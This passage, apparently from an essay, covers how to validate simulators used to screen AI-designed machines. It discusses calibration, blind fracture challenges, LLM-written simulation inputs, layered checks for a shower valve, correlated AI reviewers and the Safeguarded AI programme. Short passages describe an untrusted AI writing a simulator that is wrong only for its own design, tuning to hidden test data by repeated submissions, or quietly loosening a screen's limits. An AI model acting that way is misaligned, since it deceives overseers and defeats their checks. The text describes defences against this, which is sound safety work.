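Here x is the condition, θ the adjustable inputs and ε the measurement noise. The *model discrepancy* δ(x) is the difference between the simulator and reality that remains even with the best inputs. Analysts usually estimate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar conditions have similar errors and gives less certain estimates further from the data.

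A range screen can use δ, the measured force minus the simulated force, to set its acceptance limit. With k at 171, the simulated force from the rubber stop is up to 144 newtons too low between 1 and 5 millimetres. If the specification allows 900 newtons, the screen should subtract 144 and accept only designs with a simulated force below 756 newtons.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 that without a discrepancy term, δ, the estimates of the inputs are biased and overconfident, because more data narrows the estimate around a wrong value. A thousand further measurements of the rubber stop at the same five compressions would make the engineer surer that k is 171, although the true stiffness for small compressions is about 100. With δ included, predictions within the range of the data were correct, but the estimates of the inputs were still wrong unless the analyst also supplied realistic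 information about what δ looks like. This is because a k of 100 with a large discrepancy fits the data as well as a k of 171 with a smaller one. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) gives the rule of thumb that a discrepancy term can correct predictions but is much less able to correct inferences about the inputs. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, similarly call the method unstable for estimating inputs and more robust for prediction.

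The correction also applies only to the quantities someone measured. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) points out that a discrepancy fitted to one quantity gives no information about the error in another. The engineer can't use force measurements on the rubber stop to work out the simulator's error in predicting the stop's temperature or when the rubber tears.

### Keeping measurements from whoever builds the simulator

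A formula with five adjustable numbers can exactly match all five measurements of the rubber stop and still be badly wrong between them. A simulator's agreement with the data used to build or tune it is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate. The test needs measurements that did not influence the simulator.

Testing a simulator against measurements is difficult when an AI system wrote it, because a language model may have been trained on most published experiments. If its training data included the strength of a particular alloy bar, it may choose equations and inputs that give that strength, even without being dishonest. To guard against this, the 2022 proposal already included tests against real-world data that the AI had never had access to.

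The safest way to test a simulator is to freeze it, record its predictions, and only then do the experiment. Protein researchers have long done something similar in CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins before the measured shapes become public. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) recommends such one-time challenges because the answers can't be in anyone's training data, though some information may leak if the new cases resemble old ones. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tests AI agents in a similar way. The agents have full access to the web and to computing power, and they predict experimental results that stay hidden until scoring.

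If the measurements already exist, someone other than the simulator's developer has to hold them. *Data-Driven Reduced-Complexity Modeling of Fluid Flows* (2026) sets out rules for a contest in which participants receive starting conditions or sensor readings, submit predictions and get back a file of scores. The organisers never release the test data, but each score still reveals a little about it. An AI system that could submit a hundred versions of a simulator and keep the best would be tuning it to the hidden data, so people should use each set of measurements only once.

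An untrusted AI could also deliberately write a simulator that is accurate for everything people are likely to measure and wrong only for the machine it proposes. Testing the simulator against hidden data about ordinary machines would not expose this. People would have to wait until the simulator is finished and then choose test objects that resemble the proposed machine, such as one of its joints or a short section of its frame.

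### How well experts predict unseen results

Blind tests of human experts give some idea of how much to expect from a good simulator. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States has run three Fracture Challenges, in which teams predict how an unfamiliar metal part will tear. They get the drawings and data from some tests of the same metal, but not the result for the part itself.

In the first Sandia Fracture Challenge, in 2012, thirteen teams predicted how a flat steel plate with a slot and several holes would crack. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Boyce, Kramer and colleagues, 2014) reports a "striking lack of consistency" among the predictions. The experimental results varied too. In nine of the ten plates that one Sandia laboratory tested, the crack ran from the slot to a hole labelled D and then to hole C. In the tenth, it skipped D and went straight to C. That plate was the only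 one of the ten with both holes within 0.05 millimetres of their intended positions relative to the slot. Boyce and colleagues suspect that these machining errors, about the width of a hair, determined which way the crack went.

No team varied the plate's dimensions across the permitted tolerances in its blind prediction. Some did so afterwards to understand why there were two paths. A range screen that included the hole positions might have revealed both paths beforehand.

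The second challenge, in 2014, used a titanium sheet and two loading speeds. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge*, an overview of all three rounds by Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, says the fourteen teams did better because they had more test data and experience from the first round. Some of their remaining mistakes were in how they modelled the grips that held the sheet and the heat that builds up when metal deforms quickly.

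The third challenge used the part most like an AI-designed one, a 3D-printed steel bar with internal cavities that no ordinary machine tool could have cut. Twenty-one teams predicted the force on the bar at four stages as the testing machine stretched it, although one team gave no prediction for the last two stages. The table uses the results from *The third Sandia fracture challenge* (Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, 2019).

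| Stretch (mm) | Measured force (kN) | Lowest and highest prediction (kN) | Predictions within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.88 | 7.47 to 9.38 | 19 of 21 |
| 0.50 | 8.16 | 4.76 to 9.95 | 17 of 21 |
| 0.75 | 8.20 | 0.58 to 9.45 | 11 of 20 |
| 1.00 | 6.54 | 0.03 to 8.96 | 1 of 20 |

Every team predicted the correct crack path, so the results were much better than in 2012. Most teams also calculated the force well while the bar was stretching. They disagreed once it began to tear, and at 1 millimetre some predicted that the bar had already broken while others predicted that it was still at nearly full strength. Four of the 21 teams stayed within 15% of the measured force throughout.

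The teams' uncertainty estimates did not reliably indicate how far off their predictions might be. At 1 millimetre, one team gave a range of 7.74 to 7.76 kilonewtons, while the middle 60% of the measurements ran from 5.99 to 6.96. Other teams gave ranges several times too wide.

Fracture is among the hardest things to simulate, but some blind predictions of it have succeeded. *Calibration and Validation of a Phase-Field Model of Brittle Fracture* (2024) reports that its entry in a separate contest on brittle fracture predicted the peak force to within 2.5% of the measured average and overestimated the displacement at that force by 13%. *Damage Mechanics Challenge* (2024) describes a second entry that also matched the results closely. However, each paper covers only one team, and teams whose predictions failed have less reason to publish.

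A screen can use this pattern. If the specification requires a part to stay well below the load at which damage begins, the simulator only has to be accurate where most of the experts were right. But a part that is supposed to tear in a particular way, such as a crumple zone or a burst disc, needs physical tests.

### Widening a model until it contains the measurements

Another way to deal with model error is to stop asking for a single correct prediction. In *reachset conformance*, engineers add bounded uncertainty to a model until its reachable set contains everything they have measured, and then check the enlarged model against the specification. The method has four steps:

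1. Write an ordinary model and fit its parameters to data.
2. Add uncertain quantities to the equations, such as an unknown extra force or an error in the sensor, and let each vary between −α and α at every time step.
3. Find values of α that keep the reachable sets as small as possible while every measured run stays inside them. For suitable shapes, a standard optimisation method called linear programming does this quickly.
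4. Compute an enclosure of the enlarged model's outcomes over the operating range, and accept the design only if it doesn't touch the unsafe states.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried this on a car brake. Their test bench spins a brake disc with the inertia of an electric car's front wheel, then brakes from the equivalent of 100 kilometres an hour. They ran eight tests with the same brake and commanded pressure, but the temperature varied, and some surfaces were wet or corroded.

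An ordinary model did well when fitted to one test at a time. When it was fitted to six tests together, its mean squared error in pressure was roughly 8 to 17 times as large, because no single set of parameters suited both wet and dry brakes. Lützow and colleagues then added six uncertain quantities to the joint model, each with a bound on its size. Three of the bounds came out as zero. The other three, on how fast the pressure builds up and on the measured pressure and torque, were enough for the model to enclose all six tests. It also enclosed the two tests they had left out of the fitting.

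Two successes are not much evidence, and the theory behind the method gives a figure for how much. If each new test arises in the same way as the earlier ones, the average probability that the model will contain it is at least

1 − (number of fitted bounds) / (number of tests + 1)

With six bounds and six tests, the guaranteed probability is 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. The true probability may be far higher, but guaranteeing 95% would take 119 tests. Lützow and colleagues say that eight tests are enough only to demonstrate the method.

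More tests of the same kind would still leave gaps. Every test used a commanded pressure of 54 bar, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a driver who pumps the pedal. Each recording lasted 1.5 seconds, which is too short for the brake to fade as it might on a long descent. And 95% coverage allows one run in twenty to leave the enclosure, possibly into the unsafe region, so although step 4 proves that the model is safe, it gives only a probability that the brake is. Li and colleagues' survey uses a formula to express the general point that a guarantee about a model applies to a machine only if the assumptions connecting the two are true.

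### Designs unlike anything anyone has measured

A screen is most useful for designs that haven't been built, so the simulator has to extrapolate beyond the measurements. A statistical correction is of little help there. A typical Gaussian process drifts back towards zero away from its data, so at 10 millimetres the corrected forecast for the rubber stop would return to the simulator's uncorrected value of roughly 1,712 newtons, with a wide band of uncertainty around it. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) notes that every method of calibration needs assumptions about the form of the discrepancy to estimate the inputs accurately. The data up to 5 millimetres can't replace knowledge of how rubber behaves. An engineer who knows that it stiffens with compression can add that to the equations and extrapolate much better.

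Reachset conformance has the same limit. When Lützow and colleagues doubled one setting in the brake's pressure controller, the old model's bounds did not contain the new behaviour for part of the time between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start. They used a further test to widen the bounds. They write that without such a test there is no statistical guarantee, and engineers can only widen the bounds by judgement. An AI-designed machine may differ from earlier machines by far more than one setting.

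How far a design extrapolates from existing data depends more on the conditions its materials go through than on how unusual it looks. A stress simulator applies the same law to every small piece of a part, so a strangely shaped steel bracket at room temperature and moderate stress may be well within the range of existing data, while an ordinary-looking bracket beside a furnace is outside it. The third Sandia challenge supports this. Nobody had tested the part's shape before, but the teams had data on bars from the same printing run, and their predictions were good until the metal reached conditions their models could not handle.

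Engineers can also measure a new machine's components before building the whole machine. The brake study's main theoretical result is that if each component's model encloses that component's behaviour, connecting the models the way the components are connected gives a model that encloses the behaviour of the whole machine. This is true for components in series, in parallel and in feedback loops. For a machine with five components that each come in four versions, engineers would need 20 component studies instead of 4⁵ = 1,024 studies of complete machines.

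Joining component models widens the enclosure and requires more data. Lützow and colleagues joined a model of the hydraulic unit, with 18 fitted bounds, to a model of the friction, with 3. With 21 bounds and eight tests, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. A 95% guarantee would take 419 tests. The components must also operate under the same conditions in the machine as on the bench. If a new layout puts the hydraulic unit next to a hot motor and nobody adds that connection to the model, tests of a cool unit don't apply.

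The problem of unfamiliar designs is worse for *surrogate models*, which are fast approximations, often neural networks, that learn from many runs of a slower simulator. The surrogate in WingBench often gave excellent ratings to wings of the kind that failed in full simulation. To allow for such errors, Smyl describes running both models on a sample of designs, then adding the average difference to each surrogate prediction and widening its uncertainty by the spread of the differences. But the sample has to include designs like the new one. An AI system searching for high scores tends to move towards unfamiliar designs, for which the surrogate's errors may be much larger and all in one direction. Even a surrogate that matches its simulator perfectly will differ from reality wherever the simulator does.

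### Simulations that language models set up

Even with a well-tested simulator, someone has to describe the problem to it, and language models increasingly do this. A simulator can solve the right equations accurately for the wrong problem. Taverniers and colleagues studied this with GEOS, which reads a long file describing the rock, the fluids, the wells and the schedule. They identify four ways in which a language model can go wrong:

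- It writes something that the simulator can't read.
- It combines valid pieces into a set-up that contradicts itself or differs from the request.
- It repairs one error and breaks something that worked.
- It makes an error that goes unnoticed because the simulation runs to the end.

The third case happened during development, when a model rewrote a whole file to get rid of some warnings and also removed the instruction that started the calculation. The simulator then finished without reporting a problem, even though it had not simulated anything.

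The main experiment consisted of 80 attempts at two problems about storing carbon dioxide underground. Claude Sonnet 4.6, no longer one of the strongest models, wrote the simulation files with increasing amounts of help. Taverniers and colleagues accepted a simulation only if it finished, passed checks such as conservation of mass, and matched the request.

| Help for the language model | Files with valid structure | Accepted simulations |
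|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Documentation and working examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The same, plus ordinary code that corrects the structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The same, plus ordinary code that calculates the starting state and well pressures | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Documentation helped the model write valid files but not get the physics right. The success rate rose to 20 out of 20 because code did the calculations instead of the model. Taverniers and colleagues had used the same two problems while writing that code, so the success rate on new problems could be much lower.

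The most worrying errors passed the physical checks. One request called for injecting 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide a second for 1,460 days, then stopping and monitoring the site until day 3,650. The language model wrote files that set the rate at 5 or 10 kilograms a second and never stopped the injection. At the higher rate, the total was 12.5 times the requested amount. Checking conservation of mass did not catch these errors, because the simulated rock contained exactly as much gas as the simulated wells had injected.

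In another test, Taverniers and colleagues planted seven errors and switched off the checks on the input file. Five made the simulation crash or fail the checks on its results, but the other two passed. One gave the rock a negative density. The other made the sealing layer above the gas as permeable as the storage layer below it, which in a real project would let the gas escape.

In a range screen, the AI system could simulate a narrower range than people asked for, or enter a looser limit, and the results would still look normal. Ordinary code should therefore copy the operating range and specification from the document that people approved into the input files, and check the files against the document again before each run.

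### What credibility standards require

Regulators and engineering bodies have written rules on how much evidence a simulation needs. NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009 (revised in 2024), requires analysts to document the conditions for which they have shown a simulation to be suitable and to report the uncertainty in its results. They must also warn decision makers about any result from outside those conditions, which would include results for many AI-generated designs.

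The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for simulations of medical devices, V&V 40, bases the amount of evidence needed on risk. Engineers first state the question they want to answer and the role the simulation will play. They then judge how much the decision depends on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The greater the dependence and the possible harm, the more verification and validation the simulation needs. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance for medical device makers takes a similar approach. It covers physics-based models but not those that only learn from data, so a company can't use the guidance to justify relying on a neural network alone.

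By this reasoning, the same simulator can be good enough for one AI-designed part and not for another. If a pump bracket will spend a month on a test bench before anyone sells it, a wrong simulation wastes a month. But the safety of a stent that goes straight from the simulator into a patient depends almost entirely on the simulation, and evidence from a few older stents would not be enough.

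## Combining the simulation screen with other checks

Engineers put most designs through checks besides simulation because each kind can find faults that the others miss. A second check adds little, though, if it misses the same faults as the first.

### An AI-proposed shower valve

Suppose an AI system proposes an electronic shower valve that mixes hot and cold water. A sensor measures the mixed water's temperature, and a small controller adjusts the valve many times a second. Under the specification, the water must never stay above 45 °C for more than a second. The operating range includes hot supplies from 55 to 75 °C, cold supplies from 5 to 25 °C, and the drop in cold-water pressure when someone flushes a toilet.

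Running the cheap checks first usually saves money. If checking a design against a list of rules costs $5 and rejects 30% of designs, while a range screen costs $40 and rejects 60%, starting with the rules costs an average of 5 + 0.7 × 40 = $33 per design. Starting with the range screen costs 40 + 0.4 × 5 = $42. The table gives a workable order for the valve, with rough guesses of how long each step takes.

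| Step | Check | Time | If the valve fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design rules and hand calculation | An hour | The AI system revises the valve |
| 2 | Range screen | Hours | The AI system revises the valve |
| 3 | Second simulator and proof of the control software | Days | Engineers find out whether the valve or a simulator is wrong |
| 4 | Human review | A week | Engineers revise the valve, the specification or both |
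| 5 | Component tests | Weeks | Engineers correct the range and repeat step 2 |
| 6 | Staged tests of the whole valve | Months | Engineers re-examine the design, the simulator and the range |
| 7 | Monitoring in use | Years | The maker warns owners, repairs the valves or recalls them |

Any change to the valve sends it back to step 1, but the first two steps take less than a day.

### Checks before anyone builds the valve

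A list of design rules can reject a valve made of brass with too much lead for drinking water, which no simulation of water temperature would reveal. Hand calculation can find faults outside the part of the world that the simulator covers. Suppose the AI system has made the valve shut off the hot water in a hundredth of a second, because fast closing helps to meet the one-second limit. When moving water stops that suddenly, its pressure rises by

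Δp = ρ c Δv

where ρ is the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic metre), c is the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe (about 1,300 metres a second) and Δv is the speed the water loses. For water moving at 1.5 metres a second, the rise is 1.95 million pascals, or nearly 20 bar, which is several times the normal pressure in a house. The pipes would bang and the joints might leak. The range screen can't find this because its simulator starts at the valve's inlets and takes the supply pressures as given. If the hot pipe is ten metres long, closing the valve in a fifth of a second instead would limit the rise to about 1.5 bar.

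A second simulator can reveal errors in the first one's physics, as the stent's more detailed model did. The first simulator might model hot and cold water as fully mixed before they reach the sensor. A three-dimensional flow simulation could show a hot stream running along the far side of the pipe, so that the sensor reads four degrees too low. Each run might take hours, so engineers would use the flow simulation only for the dozen conditions in which the valve came closest to the limit.

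Formal proof can find software faults that take too long to appear in a simulation. Suppose the controller counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after 2³² milliseconds, or 49.7 days. The last sensor reading could then appear to come from the future, and the software might stop adjusting the valve. A range screen that simulates ten-minute showers, each starting with the counter at zero, would never reach this reset, but a proof can cover every value of the counter. Some evidence suggests that such proofs hold up outside the laboratory. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, reports that software components verified in a US military project withstood prolonged attacks by a team of testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard.

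Human reviewers can notice what the specification leaves out. Suppose the AI system has added a half-litre chamber after the sensor, which evens out sudden changes in temperature and improves every simulated result. The screen would pass the chamber in every condition, because the specification covers only temperature. A plumber would ask about the lukewarm water left standing in the chamber overnight, because *Legionella* bacteria grow well in it and a shower sprays them into the air that people breathe.

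AI reviewers might cost less than human ones, but they may miss most objections of this kind. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers against 1,912 concerns that people had raised about instruction files for AI coding agents. The AI reviewers found 5% to 7% of the concerns in categories that involved checking facts, but the best of them found only 2.2% in the category that depended most on judgement. The people who wrote the files later acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed, compared with 55% of those the AI reviewers found. The study counted only concerns that people raised, so it can't show how many real problems the AI reviewers found that people overlooked. Instruction files are also very different from plumbing designs, where more of the questions have factual answers.

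### Tests of real parts and whole valves

Component tests can show that a parameter lies outside the range the engineers assumed. The sensor's data sheet might give a response time of half a second, and the screen might allow for 0.3 to 0.8 seconds. On a test bench, the sensor could take two seconds because the valve's plastic housing keeps most of the flow away from it. Schiaparelli's engineers lacked a test like this for the gyroscope's saturation signal.

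*Staged tests* start where a failure would do the least harm. Engineers could run cold water through the valve at full pressure, then hot water into a drain, and then install it in a test house with thermometers under the shower instead of people. The 2022 thread that contained the range-simulator proposal includes a more exotic example, in which AI-designed nanomachines first run sealed inside a material that they couldn't break through chemically, in case some subtle part of the design doesn't work as expected. For any machine, people should also be able to stop the early stages.

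Monitoring can find faults that take years to develop, such as limescale building up on the sensor in a pattern that the simulated range left out. Ammann's plan includes software that compares incoming measurements with the mathematical model and reports when the two no longer fit. In the valve, this warning could be a light meaning that the owner should call a plumber.

A warning helps only if there is time to act on it. Zheng and colleagues recommend pairing a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one, and switching to the simpler one when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour. The valve could have an even simpler backup, a wax capsule that expands with heat and pushes the hot side shut at 48 °C without electronics. Most of the valve's safety would then depend on the capsule, which plumbers have understood for decades.

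### When a late check fails

Suppose the valve passes the first five steps, but in the test house the water temperature swings between 36 and 47 °C every eight seconds. The house has a boiler that heats water on demand. When the valve takes less hot water, the boiler is slow to turn down its flame, so the hot water gets hotter and the valve takes even less. Then the boiler turns the flame down too far, so the hot water cools and the valve takes more. The boiler and the valve each work as their makers intended, but together they make the temperature swing.

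Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call these system failures, as opposed to component failures. They write that such failures often happen because someone has drawn the system's boundary too narrowly, as the engineers here did when they drew it at the valve's inlets.

The quickest repair is to slow the controller until the swings stop. This might be enough for that boiler, but the engineers would learn little about other boilers. They should also work out why the range screen passed the valve. The screen's simulator treated the temperature of the hot supply as a parameter, so it stayed fixed during each run. The engineers had simulated supplies at 55 °C and at 75 °C, but never one whose temperature changed in response to the valve.

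They therefore have three things to correct:

- The controller has to react more slowly or predict what the boiler will do.
- The simulator has to include the boiler, which makes the hot supply's temperature part of the state.
- The operating range has to include several types of boiler, with long and short pipes.

After that, they should repeat the range screen for the valve and every other design that passed the old version. They should also test the corrected valve with a boiler whose measurements didn't go into the new model. Zheng and colleagues similarly want to use test failures to update the formal models, and constraints from the models to guide the next tests.

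The engineers should also find out why the second simulator did not reveal the problem. Someone probably gave it the same fixed supply temperatures as the first.

### What two checks miss together

Suppose a company has 1,000 bad designs and two checks, each of which misses 100 of them. If the checks miss designs independently, the second catches 90 of the 100 that the first missed, so 10 designs, or 1% of the total, get past both.

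Now suppose that half of each check's misses come from one wrong assumption that both share, such as a fixed supply temperature, so both miss the same 50 designs. Each also misses 50 of the remaining 950 for unrelated reasons, with an expected overlap of 950 × (50/950)² = 2.6. About 53 bad designs get past both checks, more than five times as many as before.

| Checks that each miss 10% | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if half of the misses are shared |
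|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

If the third check shares the wrong assumption, it is almost useless, and a mediocre check that doesn't share it would be more valuable. For example, if a test in a real house misses 30% of bad designs for unrelated reasons, adding it to the first two checks would cut the proportion of bad designs that get through from 5.3% to 1.6%.

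More checks also reject more good designs. If each of seven checks wrongly rejects 10% of good designs, independently of the others, only 0.9⁷ = 48% of good designs pass all seven. Engineers should therefore investigate a failure in a late, expensive test before discarding the valve.

### Separate programmers who made the same mistakes

The classic evidence that separate work can lead to shared errors dates from 1986. Some engineers had hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program independently, then running all the versions and using the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and Knight and Leveson ran every version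 on a million random inputs.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas only about 126 such inputs would be expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

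Copying doesn't seem to explain this, since each common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees or zero, and more than one student forgot about zero. The student with the most relevant professional experience also made several of the common mistakes.

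Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the initial tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far too large if the points are nearly in a line.

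Using several versions still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and had each group vote, which cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Voting was very effective against unusual mistakes, and the worst result fell from 10,469 failures to 419. It was much less effective against the common mistake. Although 68% of the groups never failed, those that did averaged about 416 failures, so nearly all of them probably failed on the same inputs.

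These programs solved a small geometry problem, so the rate of shared errors could be quite different for physics simulators. For very reliable software, the rate may be impossible to measure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently when failures have to be extremely rare.

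### AI systems that review each other

A company could ask several AI systems to look for flaws in the valve. How much the extra reviewers add depends on the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if every reviewer makes the same ones. Two reviewers that each miss a share m of the flaws jointly miss

m² + ρ m(1 − m)

In the example with a shared assumption, ρ was about 0.47.

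Measured correlations can be even higher. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. With this correlation, two reviewers that each miss 10% of flaws would both miss 6% of them.

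The number of independent reviewers that would provide as much information as k correlated ones is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of models with this correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli treated the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

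Choosing reviewers that differ in ability may help. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models. But the small models were wrong much more often, and a panel that included them was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A screen could send every objection to an engineer instead of having the panel vote. A weak reviewer then couldn't outvote a good one, though its false alarms would take up the engineer's time.

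*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an experiment closer to a design review, in which AI reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than simply a different model.

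All of these tasks involved text, and nobody seems to have measured how often different AI reviewers miss the same flaws in machine designs. Until someone does, a company should treat several AI reviewers as only slightly better than one. It should also give them the specification. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that an AI reviewer without one can only check code against itself. The same limit applies to reviewing a valve design, because the valve might do exactly what its drawings imply and still scald someone.

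### Simulators built on different principles

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs written by different people still shared mistakes, which supports the request in the 2022 thread for programs built on different principles. For the shower valve, one simulator could track the water's average temperature, another could compute its flow in three dimensions, and a third calculation could compare the heat entering the valve with the heat leaving it.

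The thread also suggests using narrow, readable programs to check each other. One program could search for conditions in which a physics simulator gives faulty results. Another could identify parts of the simulator that are more complicated than its job requires. People could attach formal proofs where possible. A separate program could imitate a slow simulator with less computation, so that the original could stay short enough to read.

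Another suggestion is to check whether the simulator an AI writes changes when the AI has seen the design. People could ask for a general simulator of water valves from two copies of the AI, only one of which has seen the proposed valve. If the two simulators agree about every valve except the proposed one, something is wrong. This partly addresses the worry that an untrusted AI might write a simulator that is wrong only for its own design, although both copies could still share a mistake or a motive.

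People also need a rule for when the simulators disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and switched the signals to red if their results differed. A screen can likewise hold back any design on which the simulators disagree by more than a set amount. Engineers can then build a test for the condition where the simulators disagree most, because that measurement will reveal the most about which one is wrong.

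Engineers should list the inputs and assumptions the simulators share, such as the figure for the sensor's response time, before they count agreement between the simulators as evidence.

### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a document that sets out claims about a system, the evidence for each claim and the argument that connects them. Bloomfield and Rushby think testing alone can't justify confidence for anything beyond everyday risks, and they regard an assurance case as the way to do so. Before the test in the house, part of a case for the valve might have looked like this.

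| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The water stays within the limit over the whole operating range | 3,000 random runs without a failure | The hot supply stays at one temperature during a shower |
| The simulator predicts the water temperature to within 1 °C | 40 bench tests | The bench's tank behaves like a household supply |
| The controller responds to every sensor reading within 50 milliseconds | Machine-checked proof | The reading is correct |
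| The wax capsule shuts off the hot water at 48 °C | Tests of 200 capsules | Limescale doesn't jam the capsule |

The third column is the most useful for finding shared errors. A large tank stays at nearly the same temperature, so the bench tests share the simulation's assumption, and neither gives evidence about on-demand boilers. An engineer who reads down the column has a good chance of noticing this before the valve reaches the test house.

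Bloomfield and Rushby mostly discuss machines that contain AI, such as self-driving cars. They think nobody can currently understand an AI component well enough to rule out faults in it, so they recommend surrounding it with simpler systems that limit the damage. The shower valve is an easier case because, although an AI system designed it, the finished valve contains only plastic, metal, wax and a short program, all of which people can analyse. If the AI system had put a neural network in the controller, the engineers would have to rely much more on the wax capsule.

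### Two schemes for cars

Regulators already combine these kinds of evidence for self-driving cars. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the system must undergo virtual, track and road tests, and the manufacturer must document a safety case (an assurance case about safety). UN News (2026) adds that simulation tools must meet strict credibility criteria and that manufacturers must keep monitoring their cars after they go on sale.

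The evidence also covers the manufacturer's organisation, which must have a safety management system for the car's whole life. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which summarises the draft, mentions regular independent audits from inside and outside the company. An audit can find faults that no test of a car would show, such as the lack of a procedure for passing drivers' complaints to engineers.

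The rules contain few fixed thresholds. In records published by GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the working group explains that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass or fail tests. This suits machines that differ greatly from one another, as AI-generated designs often do. But the result then depends on how well the auditors can spot a weak argument, whereas a range screen with a fixed limit leaves less room for persuasion. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes the rules as a beginning rather than "definitive validation", and says experience on the road will be the true test.

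Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their star ratings, uses simulation for some of its crash assessments. It began with far-side impacts, in which something hits the side of the car away from the driver. Carmakers simulate the crashes and submit the results, and Euro NCAP compares some of them with recordings from physical tests of the same model. If the two match well enough, simulated crashes with no physical test can also count towards the rating.

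The maker of the shower valve could likewise test the valve physically in six conditions and rely on simulation for the thousands in between. The six should include the conditions in which the simulated water came closest to the limit, and someone other than the maker should choose some of them.

### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aims to combine a model, a specification and a proof. It follows an approach that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) divides into three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides a proof that the system meets the specification in the model. In a range screen that uses enclosures, the simulator, the specification and the enclosure program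 play similar roles.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original plan, asks for a guarantee of the form

P(unsafe outcome, starting from condition C) ≤ p, for every C in I

where I is a possibly infinite family of plausible starting conditions and p is a small probability. This is less strict than a range screen, which allows no failures at all in the simulated range. It is stricter than an average over random runs, because the limit has to hold separately for every condition. In the earlier example of rockets that met the overall limit even though the slow ones failed 2% of the time, the average would pass but this guarantee would not.

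The plan assigns work according to how much each party is trusted. Advanced AI systems help write the models and search for the proofs, teams of people audit the models and specifications, and a small, verified program checks each proof. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper" because an AI system would have to pass it before controlling something like a power grid. The programme dealt with AI controllers rather than AI-designed hardware, but the same three parts could be used to check a valve.

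Since November 2025, ARIA has cancelled the programme's plan to spend £18 million on developing specialised AI for this work, because general AI systems were improving faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive soon anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing models and checking proofs.

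ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. Power grids, medical devices and other physical systems remain possible later applications, but the programme is due to end in 2027. It may produce useful tools for engineers who want to check AI-designed machines this way, but probably few worked examples.

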